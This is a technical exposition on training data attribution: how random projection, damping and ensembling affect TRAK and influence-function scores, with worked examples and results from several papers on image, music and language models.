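Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, equal curvature in all directions and 50,000 training examples whose gradients have length 1 and point in random directions. The table shows an example's score on itself (the signal) and the typical score between unrelated examples (the noise), scaled so that the unprojected signal is 1.

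| Projected dimensions | Signal | Noise | Signal over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 16 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 4 |

The ratio of the signal to a typical chance score is $\sqrt d$ before projection and $\sqrt k$ afterwards. Among 50,000 chance scores, the largest is usually a little over four times the typical one. With $k = 16$, the largest chance score is therefore about as large as the signal, and even an exact copy of the query may not rank first.

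With $k = 100$, a copy of the query still stands out, but a training example that resembles it less closely is hard to tell from noise. An example whose gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the query's would score 30 times the noise without projection, but only three times the noise with it. Dozens of unrelated examples will exceed that level by chance.

The signal also varies at random, because the subspace contains more of some gradients than of others. The relative spread is about $\sqrt{2/k}$, or 14 per cent for $k = 100$ and 35 per cent for $k = 16$. Two examples with the same true effect on themselves can therefore get noticeably different scores.

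### Steep and flat directions

If the curvature varies, projection distorts some directions much more than others. LeJeune, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotics of the Sketched Pseudoinverse*, prove that for large matrices, projecting and inverting has the same first-order effect as adding a ridge penalty:

$$P(P^{\top}GP)^{-1}P^{\top} \approx (G+\mu I)^{-1}$$

TRAK thus has a form of damping built in, although its formula has no damping term. Multiplying both sides by $G$ and taking the trace gives $k$ on the left, so $\mu$ is the value that makes the trace of $G(G+\mu I)^{-1}$ equal to $k$. A direction with curvature $c$ then keeps a share $c/(c+\mu)$ of its contribution to the score. If all the curvatures are equal, this share is $k/d$, as before.

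Suppose instead that 100 of the 10,000 directions have a curvature of 1,000 and the rest have a curvature of 1. With $k = 1{,}000$, $\mu$ is about 10, so projection preserves 99 per cent of the contribution from the steep directions but only 9 per cent from the flat ones. If one example has a true effect of 1 through the steep directions and another has a true effect of 2 through the flat ones, their projected scores are about 0.99 and 0.18, which reverses their order. Projection removes most of the extra weight that the Hessian's inverse gives to the flat directions.

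Tong and colleagues prove that, for a fixed gradient, the share kept lies roughly between $k/(d\kappa)$ and $\kappa k/d$ and never exceeds 1, where $\kappa$ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. The two limits coincide when all curvatures are equal, but in the example $\kappa$ is 1,000 and the limits are 0.0001 and 1, so they barely narrow the range of possible shares. Hu and colleagues prove that, without damping, the score is exact for every pair of training gradients only if $k$ is at least the rank of $G$, the number of directions with any curvature.

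### The condition on the projected dimension

Tong and colleagues' projection theorem extends the two scaling laws to nonlinear models with well-conditioned curvature. The table leaves out constants and slowly growing factors.

| Query | ALO score | Projected score |
|---|---|---|
| The removed example | $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2/n$ | at least $(\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2/n)\,(k/d)$ |
| Independent | at most $\lVert\theta^*\rVert/n$ | at most $(\lVert\theta^*\rVert/n)\,\sqrt{k/d}$ |

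Dividing the first row by the second gives a gap of $\|\theta^*\|$ before projection and $\|\theta^*\|\sqrt{k/d}$ afterwards. The gap is sure to survive only if the second number is much larger than 1, which means

$$k \gg \frac{d}{\|\theta^*\|^2}$$

The length of the true parameter vector matters because Tong and colleagues scale the inputs to keep the model's outputs of order 1, however large the model is. A longer vector therefore needs smaller inputs, with a variance of order $1/\|\theta^*\|^2$ in each direction. The gradients have a similar variance, so unrelated ones overlap by only about $1/\|\theta^*\|$. If every parameter is of order 1, then $\|\theta^*\|^2$ is about $d$, and the gap shrinks from $\sqrt d$ to $\sqrt k$, as in the example with 10,000 parameters.

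The theorem's other assumptions imply that $\|\theta^*\|^2$ cannot be far below $d$. If a gradient has a variance of order $1/\|\theta^*\|^2$ in each of $d$ directions, its squared length is about $d/\|\theta^*\|^2$, and Tong and colleagues also assume that gradient lengths stay bounded, apart from logarithmic factors. The condition therefore only requires $k$ to be larger than some slowly growing factor. This requirement is mild only for models with nearly even curvature. The theorem gives no usable value of $k$ for a deep network, where the curvature is very uneven and $\theta^*$ is unknown.

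The results of the three-class simulation with 200 parameters matched the scaling laws well. Reducing $k$ from 100 to 50 should halve the scores of related examples and divide those of unrelated ones by 1.41. The 95th percentiles fell by a factor of 2.0 for related examples and 1.56 for unrelated ones.

### What averaging repairs

Averaging over $M$ networks, each with its own projection, leaves the signal at $k/d$ of its original size. The chance scores partly cancel, because they differ from one network to the next, and so the noise falls by a further factor of $\sqrt M$. Tong and colleagues conclude that the condition on $k$ becomes a condition on the product:

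$$Mk \gg \frac{d}{\|\theta^*\|^2}$$

In the example with 10,000 parameters, averaging over 25 networks with $k = 16$ raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 4 to 20, the same as a single projection with $k = 400$. Inverting the 25 small matrices also takes far fewer operations than inverting the single 400-row matrix.

Averaging over several projections for a single network helps in a similar way, but to a limited extent. The average approaches $(G+\mu I)^{-1}$ rather than $G^{-1}$, so averaging removes the randomness of the projection but not the shrinkage or the distortion between steep and flat directions. With equal curvature, the signal-to-noise ratio can never exceed the original 100, because the full gradients still overlap by chance.

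Park and colleagues found signs of this built-in damping on CIFAR-2. As they increased $k$, the LDS rose and then fell, and the best $k$ was larger when they averaged over more networks. They suggest that a low dimension has a regularising effect but also makes the dot products less accurate. Averaging over more networks also reduces noise, so it probably reduces the need for damping.

### The bias from averaging two factors

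The condition on $Mk$ applies to averages of the finished scores. TRAK instead averages the loss slope and the rest of the score separately across networks, then multiplies the two averages. The result differs from the average of the finished scores by the covariance of the two factors across networks.

Suppose half the networks give one training example a loss slope of size 0.1 and a remaining factor of 1, and the other half give it 0.5 and 3. The finished scores average $(0.1 + 1.5)/2 = 0.8$, but TRAK averages each factor separately and then multiplies, which gives $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$. For a second example, the remaining factors are swapped, so 0.1 goes with 3 and 0.5 with 1. Its finished scores average 0.4, but its TRAK score is also 0.6. TRAK therefore ranks the two examples equally, although the first should score twice as high as the second, and adding more networks in the same proportions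 would not change this.

Tong and colleagues argue that the bias is too small to close the gap between related and unrelated examples, because it follows the same scaling laws as the scores. The bias still changes the sizes of the scores. Park and colleagues chose separate averaging mainly for numerical stability, and its higher LDS suggests that this gain outweighs the bias. Projecting a single network repeatedly does not cause this bias, because the loss slope is the same each time.

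### Measuring the gain from repeated projections

TRAK normally draws a new projection for every network, so its gain from averaging combines the effect of using more networks with the effect of using more projections. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these effects in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*. Their main proposal is to reuse each trained network many times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of its units on each pass. Each pass also uses a new projection, so they repeated the experiment with dropout turned off to isolate the effect of the projections. They used a small network with about 110,000 parameters, trained on handwritten digits, and set $k$ to 2,048. The table shows the LDS.

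| Passes per network | 1 network | 3 networks | 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| 10, new projections only | 0.210 | 0.335 | 0.398 |
| 25, new projections only | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| 25, with dropout as well | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

With one network, ten projections raised the LDS by 0.088, and fifteen more added only 0.007. A single projection was therefore a large source of noise, even with 2,048 dimensions for 5,000 training images, and ten projections removed most of it. Twenty-five projections of one network did as well as three networks with one projection each, without further training. But five networks with one projection each did better than one network with 25, so averaging over networks must also reduce errors that more projections do not. Dropout seems to provide some of the same benefit, as it accounts for about half of the gain from 25 passes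 of one network.

### Errors from thresholding

Soft thresholding removes noise that remains after averaging, but it can also erase real effects if the threshold (the amount it takes off each score) is too large. Tong and colleagues suggest a threshold of order $\|\theta^*\|/n$, the size of unrelated scores before projection. In the example with 10,000 parameters, that is 0.01. For $k = 100$, this would erase even the score of an exact copy, which projection has reduced to 0.01. The threshold therefore has to shrink along with the noise. Park and colleagues don't need to know the noise level, because they choose the threshold that gives the highest LDS on networks they have already trained.

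A threshold of 0.004 would remove nearly all the chance scores for $k = 100$. It would also reduce a score of 0.010 to 0.006 and one of 0.005 to 0.001, changing the ratio between them from two to six. The order of the remaining scores stays the same, but predictions for groups of examples can change. A hundred examples that contribute 0.003 each add up to 0.3, thirty times the score of the copy, and thresholding sets their total to zero. This may be why thresholding did not help on the two-class tasks, where Park and colleagues suspect that each prediction depends on more training examples.

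## How large the projection must be, and what damping changes

Without damping, a projection to $k$ dimensions preserves every influence score only if $k$ is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which in a large network is about the number of training examples. With damping $\lambda$, $k$ only has to exceed a multiple of the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions whose curvature is large compared with $\lambda$. However, the $\lambda$ that makes projected scores most accurate usually differs from the one whose scores best predict the effect of retraining.

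These results come from Hu and colleagues, whose theory covers scores of the form

$$\tau_\lambda(g, g') = g^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g'$$

where $g$ is a training example's gradient and $g'$ is the query's. They average the curvature over the training examples instead of summing it, and $G$ has that meaning from here on. A damping of $\lambda$ on this scale equals $n\lambda$ on the summed one. The projected score is

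$$\tilde\tau_\lambda(g, g') = (P^{\top}g)^{\top}(P^{\top}GP+\lambda I)^{-1}(P^{\top}g')$$

With damping, the scale of $P$ matters, so its entries need variance $1/k$, which preserves gradients' squared lengths on average.

### The rank barrier

The range of $G$ contains every direction in which the matrix has curvature. If $k$ is smaller than the rank of $G$, every projection loses at least one of these directions, so some nonzero gradient $g$ in the range has $P^{\top}g = 0$. The projected score of $g$ on itself is then zero, while the true undamped score is positive, so the relative error is 100 per cent. Hu and colleagues conclude that when $k$ is below the rank, no bound on relative error can hold for every pair of gradients in the range. Many individual pairs may still have accurate scores.

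If the projection loses no direction, all undamped scores in the range are exact, even though the projection distorts lengths and angles. The distortion affects both the gradients and the curvature, and inverting the curvature cancels it. For example, tripling a direction multiplies both gradients by 3 and the curvature by 9, so the score stays the same, since $3 \times 3/9 = 1$. Once $k$ reaches the rank, a projection with normally distributed entries has probability 1 of losing no direction.

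In a network with more parameters than training examples, the gradients of the $n$ examples are normally linearly independent, so the gradient matrix has rank $n$. With 50,000 examples, exact scores would therefore require 50,000 projected dimensions, but TRAK typically uses a few thousand.

Exact undamped scores are not very useful in such a network anyway. When the training gradients are independent, the inverse removes all overlap between them, so every training example scores exactly zero against every other, however similar the two are. A new query's scores are $n$ times the coefficients that express its gradient (or the part of it in the range) as a combination of training gradients. A small change in the query's gradient can change these coefficients greatly. If two training gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.01)$, a query gradient of $(1, 0.02)$ has coefficients $-1$ and $2$, while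 $(1, -0.02)$ has coefficients $3$ and $-2$.

### Effective dimension

Explicit damping stabilises the scores by shrinking flat directions, just as projection does, with $\lambda$ in place of $\mu$: a direction with curvature $c$ keeps a share $c/(c+\lambda)$. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, therefore describe damping as a soft limit on the number of components in the score. The effective dimension is the sum of these shares over all directions:

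$$d_\lambda = \operatorname{tr}\left(G(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\right) = \sum_j \frac{c_j}{c_j+\lambda}$$

Suppose $G$ has 5,000 directions with curvature, and the $j$th has curvature $c_j = 1/j^2$. The largest curvature is then 1 and the smallest is 0.00000004.

| Damping $\lambda$ | Effective dimension |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 0.00000001 | 4,636 |
| 0.000001 | 1,373 |
| 0.0001 | 155 |
| 0.01 | 15 |

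With damping $\lambda = 0.0001$, only 100 directions have a curvature of at least $\lambda$. They contribute about half of the effective dimension of 155, and the other 4,900 contribute the rest. The effective dimension is never larger than the rank, and is much smaller when most curvatures are far below $\lambda$.

### The bound and its proof

Hu and colleagues prove that there is a constant $C$ such that, if

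$$k \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d_\lambda + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every pair of gradients in the range of $G$. The projected score differs from the unprojected one by at most $\varepsilon$ times the geometric mean of the two gradients' undamped scores on themselves, $\tau_0(g,g)$ and $\tau_0(g',g')$.

The number of parameters does not appear in the condition. As in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many dimensions. The effective dimension replaces the lemma's logarithm of the number of points.

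The first step of the proof is to write each gradient as $g = G^{1/2}y$, so the unprojected score becomes $y^{\top}G(G+\lambda I)^{-1}y'$. The projected score has the same form, with $G$ replaced by a random estimate of it, $K = G^{1/2}PP^{\top}G^{1/2}$. The two scores are close if $K+\lambda I$ approximates $G+\lambda I$ with small relative error in every direction.

This is much easier to achieve than making $K$ close to $G$. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 0.00001 and the projection doubles it. Without damping, the inverse in that direction halves. With a damping of 0.001, the sum of curvature and damping changes only from 0.00101 to 0.00102, so the inverse changes by about 1 per cent. The projection therefore has to be accurate only where the curvature is not negligible next to $\lambda$. The proof weights a direction with curvature $c$ by $c/(c+\lambda)$, and these weights add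 up to $d_\lambda$. An older argument requires accuracy in every direction of the range, so it needs $k$ to be of order $r/\varepsilon^2$, where $r$ is the rank.

In the worst case, the dependence on $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ cannot be improved. Hu and colleagues show this with a matrix that has curvature exactly $\lambda$ in $q$ directions and almost none elsewhere, so its effective dimension is about $q/2$. With probability at least 3/80, a normally distributed projection distorts the curvature in some direction by at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{q/k}$. If $k$ is much smaller than $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$, a gradient along that direction has an error of order $\varepsilon$. This gradient depends on the projection, because it lies where the distortion is largest. Gradients fixed in advance may need fewer dimensions, and so may a projection fitted to the data.

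### Typical errors and worst-case errors

The error bound is relative to the undamped scores, which can be far larger than the damped ones. Suppose the curvature matrix is the empirical Fisher matrix, the average of $gg^{\top}$ over the training examples' loss gradients, with 5,000 independent gradients. Each example's undamped score on itself is then $n = 5{,}000$, while the average damped score of an example on itself is $d_\lambda$. With the curvatures above and a damping of 0.0001, that average is 155, or 3 per cent of the undamped score. A tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would allow an error of 500.

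Typical errors should be much smaller. The theorem of LeJeune and colleagues, which describes projection as a form of damping, also covers projections with explicit damping. The effective damping rises from $\lambda$ to a larger value $\mu$ that satisfies

$$\lambda = \mu\left(1 - \frac{d_\mu}{k}\right)$$

Solving this equation for the same curvatures and $\lambda = 0.0001$ gives the following values.

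| Projected dimensions | $k/d_\lambda$ | Effective damping $\mu$ | Average score on itself, relative to no projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 1 | 0.00026 | 62% |
| 310 | 2 | 0.00016 | 78% |
| 1,550 | 10 | 0.00011 | 95% |
| 15,500 | 100 | 0.000101 | 99.5% |

Projecting to ten times the effective dimension therefore shrinks a training example's average score on itself by only about 5 per cent. Individual scores also vary at random around these averages.

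### Leakage from new queries

All training gradients lie in the range of the empirical Fisher matrix, but a new query's gradient usually lies partly outside it. The outside part is perpendicular to every training gradient, so it has no effect on the unprojected score, with or without damping. After projection, it can overlap with the training gradients and produce a spurious score, which Hu and colleagues call leakage.

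Suppose a model has two parameters and a single training gradient, $(1, 0)$, so $G$ has curvature 1 in the first direction and none in the second. A query with gradient $(0, 1)$ has a true score of zero. The random vector $(3, 4)$ projects the training gradient to 3, the query's gradient to 4 and the curvature to 9. The projected score is $3 \times 4/9 = 1.33$, which is larger than the training example's score on itself, which is 1 with or without the projection. A projection dimension equal to the rank of $G$ therefore makes scores exact for queries within the range of $G$, but does not prevent leakage for queries outside it.

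For a set of $m$ queries, Hu and colleagues bound the leakage when $k$ is at least of order $(r + \log(m/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. This condition depends on the full rank even with damping. For a gradient $g$ and a query whose outside part is $g'_\perp$, the damped bound is

$$|\tilde\tau_\lambda(g, g'_\perp)| \le \varepsilon\,\|g\|\,\|g'_\perp\|\left(\frac1\lambda + \frac{2\|G\|}{\lambda^2}\right)$$

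where $\|G\|$ is the largest curvature. With a largest curvature of 1 and a damping of 0.0001, the bracket is about 200 million. But no unprojected damped score between gradients of length 1 can exceed $1/\lambda = 10{,}000$, so the bound is uninformative unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, leakage fell quickly as $k$ grew, which suggests that the bound is very pessimistic.

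### Factorised projections

A large $k$ requires a lot of memory, partly because the projection matrix itself is large. For a model with 8 billion parameters and $k$ of about 4,000, Choe and colleagues estimate that an ordinary projection matrix would take up 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, replaces it with small matrices that take up about 1 gigabyte.

LoGra uses the structure of gradients in a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. For one token (a word or piece of a word), the gradient with respect to the weights is the outer product of the layer's input and the loss gradient at the layer's output. LoGra projects the input to $k_A$ numbers and the output gradient to $k_E$ numbers, takes the outer product of these two shorter vectors, and sums the results over the tokens. This gives a projected gradient with $k = k_A k_E$ entries without constructing the full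 gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, projecting both sides to 64 dimensions gives $k = 4{,}096$. The two projection matrices together have about 0.5 million entries, while a single matrix projecting the full gradient to the same size would have 69 billion.

Hu and colleagues analyse such projections for a curvature matrix with the same structure, $G = A \otimes E$, where $A$ describes the inputs, $E$ describes the output gradients, and the curvatures of $G$ are all the products of a curvature of $A$ and one of $E$. Without damping, each projection must reach the rank of its own factor. With damping, it is enough that

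$$k_A \ge C\,\frac{d_{\lambda/\|E\|}(A)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad k_E \ge C\,\frac{d_{\lambda/\|A\|}(E)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The total $k$ is the product of the two factors' projection dimensions, so it grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the tolerance therefore requires 16 times as many dimensions instead of four times as many. Hu and colleagues argue that this increase is real, because each factor's projection has to be accurate on its own.

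The product of the two effective dimensions can also be much larger than the effective dimension of $G$. If $A$ and $E$ both have the curvatures $1/j^2$ from the earlier example and $\lambda$ is 0.0001, the effective dimension of $G$ is about 900. $A$ and $E$ each have an effective dimension of 155, so the product of their effective dimensions is about 24,000.

LoGra still performs well in practice, perhaps because it allows a much larger $k$. Choe and colleagues compared attribution methods on three networks small enough to retrain many times, giving each method a single trained network. LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC and clearly above TRAK on the two image tasks where they tested all three methods. Unlike the theory, LoGra does not assume that the curvature factorises, and it computes the projected Fisher matrix directly.

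The largest gain is in speed. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, LoGra compared about 79,000 pairs of training examples and queries per second, against 12 for EK-FAC. LoGra stores the projected gradients of a billion tokens in 3.5 terabytes, while EK-FAC has to recompute every training gradient for each batch of queries.

Choe and colleagues also tried replacing the random matrices with the directions in which the inputs and output gradients vary most. This keeps the steepest directions and drops the others entirely, whereas damping only reduces their influence. The change improved results on both image tasks but worsened them on GPT-2, a small language model, possibly because their curvature approximation did not suit that architecture.

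### Sparse projections

An ordinary projection multiplies every entry of the gradient by $k$ random numbers. A sparse projection can add each entry, with a random sign, to one of the $k$ outputs. The amount of computation then doesn't depend on $k$, and zero entries require none. Individual examples' gradients often have many zeros, because common activation functions set many units to zero.

In *GraSS*, Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) reduce the work further by keeping a random subset of the gradient's entries, called a random mask, and then applying a sparse projection to that subset. They tested the combination with TRAK on a ResNet-9 image network and on a Music Transformer, which generates piano music. The table gives the LDS at $k = 8{,}192$, with projection time in seconds in brackets. The first method in the table is a fast structured version of an ordinary projection.

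| Projection | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 | Music Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast structured | 0.475 (82) | 0.401 (270) |
| Sparse | 0.475 (17) | 0.386 (21) |
| GraSS | 0.455 (0.4) | 0.341 (2.7) |
| Random mask only | 0.424 (0.1) | 0.147 (0.5) |

Sparse projection loses little or no accuracy here. A mask alone works surprisingly well on the image network but badly on the music one. The theory of Hu and colleagues covers the usual sparse projections but not masks, which can miss a gradient entirely if its large entries fall outside those the mask keeps. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues leave open why masks give good results.

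For linear layers, a method called FactGraSS combines masks with LoGra's factorisation. On GPT-2 with 4,096 dimensions per layer, it reached an LDS of 0.236 in 6 seconds, compared with 0.234 in 22 seconds for LoGra. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it compressed gradients about 2.7 times as fast as LoGra. Computing and saving the gradients was only about 17 per cent faster overall, because other steps take most of the time.

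With fast projections, storage becomes the main obstacle to a larger $k$. *LoRIF* (2026) reports that loading stored gradients takes about 96 per cent of the time needed to answer a query. It treats each layer's projected gradient as a matrix and stores a low-rank approximation, which reduces $k$ numbers per layer to a small multiple of $\sqrt k$. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) instead stores each number in a single bit, so 16 kilobytes can hold about 131,000 numbers rather than about 4,000 at the usual four bytes each. With less than 16 kilobytes per example, the method remained competitive with compression methods that used over 100 times as much storage.

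### Accurate projections and useful scores

Hu and colleagues tested their theory on logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on handwritten digits, and on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2. Each experiment used 5,000 training examples and 500 test queries, so the rank of the empirical Fisher matrix was at most 5,000. The matrix's curvatures fell off quickly, which made the effective dimension much smaller than the rank at moderate damping. They repeated every test with five different sparse projections.

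They divided each error by $\sqrt{\tau_0(g,g)\,\tau_0(g',g')}$, as in the bound, and plotted the 95th percentile against $k/d_\lambda$. The error began to fall as predicted once $k$ was about as large as the effective dimension, so the constant in the theorem seems modest in these three cases.

The error was smallest with strong damping and a large $k$, but the LDS was highest at an intermediate damping. Strong damping reduces the error partly because both the projected and the unprojected score approach zero as $\lambda$ grows, while the undamped scores in the denominator stay the same. It also removes information about the flat directions, which *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) finds essential for good influence estimates. A projection can therefore reproduce the damped scores almost perfectly even when those scores predict retraining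 badly.

This also helps explain the CIFAR-2 test in which Park and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS rises and then falls as $k$ grows. TRAK's built-in damping is the value at which the effective dimension equals $k$. With the curvatures $1/j^2$, raising $k$ about ninefold, from 155 to 1,373, lowers the damping a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.000001. Increasing $k$ in the test therefore made the projection more precise but also weakened the damping, and the LDS probably fell once the damping became too weak.

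Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tested this by varying $k$ and an explicit damping term separately. At $k = 8{,}192$, TRAK performed poorly with weak damping, but with well-chosen damping it reached a higher LDS than at smaller values of $k$. They conclude that the decline in the original test occurred because the damping was not tuned enough. LoGra also became more sensitive to damping as $k$ grew.

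Damping also matters for methods without projection. In one test of influence functions with an iterative solver, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The best settings differed between datasets and networks, so a default value from one paper may work badly elsewhere.

### Choosing the damping and the dimension

Hu and colleagues recommend first trying a range of damping values with a large $k$ and a small validation set, and keeping the value that gives the best LDS or the best result on the task the scores are for. They then recommend fixing that damping and raising $k$ until it is at least $C$ times the effective dimension. In their experiments, a $C$ between 10 and 100 was enough to come close to the best LDS.

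The first stage is expensive when it relies on the LDS, because it requires networks retrained on many subsets. Wang and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the original network. For each query, they compute

$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}}, \qquad t_j = \nabla f_q^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-j}\,G\,\nabla f_q$$

and choose the damping at which the average of $\xi$ over a set of queries is closest to 0.5. The quantity $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how similar the divisors $c+\lambda$ are across the directions that matter for the query. It approaches 1 when $\lambda$ is much larger than all the curvatures, because every direction then has nearly the same divisor and the score is just a rescaled dot product. It is small when the divisors differ widely, so that a few flat directions can dominate. A value of 0.5 is a compromise between the two extremes.

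The rule has a partial theoretical basis. Wang and colleagues prove that increasing the damping raises a Pearson version of the LDS as long as $\xi$ stays below a threshold that would require retraining to compute. They use 0.5 instead because it worked in their experiments, and report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well. In six settings, including the ResNet-9 and the Music Transformer, the rule gave a much higher LDS than no damping and often came close to the best value. It also worked for TRAK, although they derived it for influence functions with the empirical Fisher matrix. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed percentile of the curvatures did not work consistently.

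For the curvatures $1/j^2$, and a query whose squared gradient in each direction is proportional to the curvature there, the rule gives a damping of about 0.019. The effective dimension is then about 11, so the second stage needs a $k$ between 110 and 1,100. If validation gave a damping of 0.0001 instead, the range would be 1,550 to 15,500. The upper end of that range is about three times the rank of 5,000, so a small projection is not always sufficient even with damping.

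## The three steps compared on the same models

Of TRAK's three approximations, the leave-one-out formula (ALO) loses almost no accuracy, linearisation loses some, and random projection can lose the most. Tong and colleagues showed this by computing the true effect, the linearised effect, the ALO score and the projected score for the same pairs of training example and query. They used simulated data and photographs, with models small enough to retrain without each example.

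### Related and unrelated pairs in a simulation

The simulated model is a softmax regression with three classes and $p = 100$ input features. Fixing the third class's score at zero leaves $d = 200$ parameters. The inputs are normally distributed and slightly correlated, and the labels come from the model itself, as the theory assumes. The query is the removed example in a related pair and a new draw from the same distribution in an unrelated pair.

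The table compares the weakest related pairs with the strongest unrelated ones. Each ratio is the 5th percentile of the related scores divided by the 95th percentile of the unrelated scores, both in absolute value.

| Quantity | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True effect | 1.66 |
| Linearised effect | 1.49 |
| ALO score | 1.49 |
| Projected score, $k = 150$ | 1.42 |
| Projected score, $k = 100$ | 1.11 |
| Projected score, $k = 50$ | 0.89 |
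| Projected score, $k = 20$ | 0.42 |

A cut-off that includes at least 95 per cent of the related pairs and at most 5 per cent of the unrelated ones exists if the ratio is above one, but not if it is below one. Linearisation lowers the ratio by about a tenth, and ALO leaves it unchanged. Projecting to half the dimensions then lowers it by another quarter, and it falls below one somewhere between 100 and 50 dimensions.

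The test is lenient. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would wrongly flag 2,500 examples in a training set of 50,000 unrelated ones. Even the true effect reaches only 1.66.

The failure at $k = 20$ is also weak evidence about how TRAK performs at its usual size. When the curvature is nearly even, separation depends mostly on the number of dimensions kept, $k$, rather than the fraction kept, so keeping 4,000 of 10 million dimensions could work better than keeping 20 of 200.

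Tong and colleagues also varied $n$ and $p$ to see how fast each error shrinks or grows. They set the squared length of the true parameter vector to $p$.

| Quantity | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | $p/n$ | $\sqrt p/n$ |
| Linearisation error | $p/n$ | $\sqrt p/n$ |
| ALO error | below $p^{3/2}/n^2$ | about $p/n^2$ |
| Projected score | $(p/n)\,(k/d)$ | $(\sqrt p/n)\,\sqrt{k/d}$ |

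The linearisation error shrinks at the same rate as the effect, while the ALO error shrinks much faster, and faster than the theorems guarantee. Relative to the effect, the ALO error is of order $\sqrt p/n$, or about 0.2 per cent for 100 features and 5,000 examples, ignoring constants. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved the same rate for a single Newton step in logistic regression.

### Rankings on CIFAR-10

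CIFAR-10 is a harder test of the theory because the labels of real photographs do not come from the fitted model. Tong and colleagues reduced each photograph to 200 random combinations of its pixel values and trained a softmax regression on these features. This reduction is separate from TRAK's projection of the gradients. The model has 1,800 parameters and classifies 39 per cent of the test photographs correctly.

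They took 100 test photographs as queries and 100 training photographs as candidates. They computed the true effect for all 10,000 pairs and checked whether each approximation ranked the candidates correctly. The table covers the candidates with the most positive scores, whose removal raises the log-odds of the correct class. The overlap is the share of the true top 5, 10, 20 or 50 that also appears in the estimated list.

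| Score | Top candidate correct | Overlap, top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised | 74 of 100 | 0.790 | 0.772 | 0.760 | 0.805 |
| ALO | 75 of 100 | 0.788 | 0.772 | 0.759 | 0.805 |
| Projected, $k = 1{,}350$ | 68 of 100 | 0.648 | 0.576 | 0.575 | 0.674 |
| Projected, $k = 900$ | 44 of 100 | 0.508 | 0.473 | 0.474 | 0.628 |
| Projected, $k = 450$ | 26 of 100 | 0.352 | 0.343 | 0.390 | 0.586 |
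| Random guessing | 1 of 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The last row gives the overlap expected by chance, which is 0.5 for the top 50 because that list contains half the candidates. The projected scores at $k = 450$ overlap by 0.586, only 17 per cent of the way from chance to a perfect list, compared with 61 per cent for the linearised scores.

Projection disrupts the rest of the list sooner than the top candidate. Keeping three quarters of the dimensions loses only seven correct top candidates but lowers the top-ten overlap from 0.77 to 0.58. This is probably because the largest effect is often much larger than the others, while those further down are so close together that a little noise can reorder them.

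Putting the top candidates in the correct order is much harder than identifying them. After linearisation, the top three were in the correct order for 24 queries and the top five for 6. No method ordered the top ten correctly for any query. Results for the most negative scores were similar, with the first place correct for 73 queries after linearisation and 30 at $k = 450$.

Tong and colleagues give no error bars for these rankings. With 100 queries, the standard error of each count is around 4 or 5, so the difference between 74 and 75 is well within chance, and the drop to 68 may be chance too. The drops to 44 and 26 are far too large to be due to chance.

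An earlier pair of tests helps to explain why the order changes before any projection. In both, Tong and colleagues shrank the photographs to 8 by 8 pixels and used the pixel values as features. With all ten classes, none of the 100 estimated lists of the five most positive scores matched the true list in order. With only aeroplanes and cars, 89 of the 100 lists from the ALO scores matched. Linearising the log-odds causes no error when there are two classes, so it is the most likely cause of the failure with ten, although the two models also differ in size and amount of data.

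### Finding an example and paying for it

The simulation supports using the scores to find a copy of the query in the training data if the projection is large enough, but the support is weaker for examples that only resemble the query. In a further simulation, Tong and colleagues varied the resemblance and measured the ratio of each example's score on the new query to its score on itself. The ratio roughly followed the resemblance, but it scattered more widely as $k$ fell. A moderate score from a small projection could therefore come from a moderately related example or from an unrelated one whose score was raised by chance.

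The CIFAR-10 rankings are a different kind of test, because Tong and colleagues drew the candidates at random without trying to include any close to the query. A real training set might contain a near-duplicate of the query, which would be easier to find. It would also contain thousands more candidates, many nearly tied, which would make the exact order harder to recover.

In the ten-class test with shrunken photographs, linearisation picked the wrong top candidate for 32 of 100 queries, even though the linearised and true effects had a correlation of 0.916 across all pairs. This may not matter to someone who reads the top 20 candidates to understand an error, but it matters to someone who deletes or relabels only the first one.

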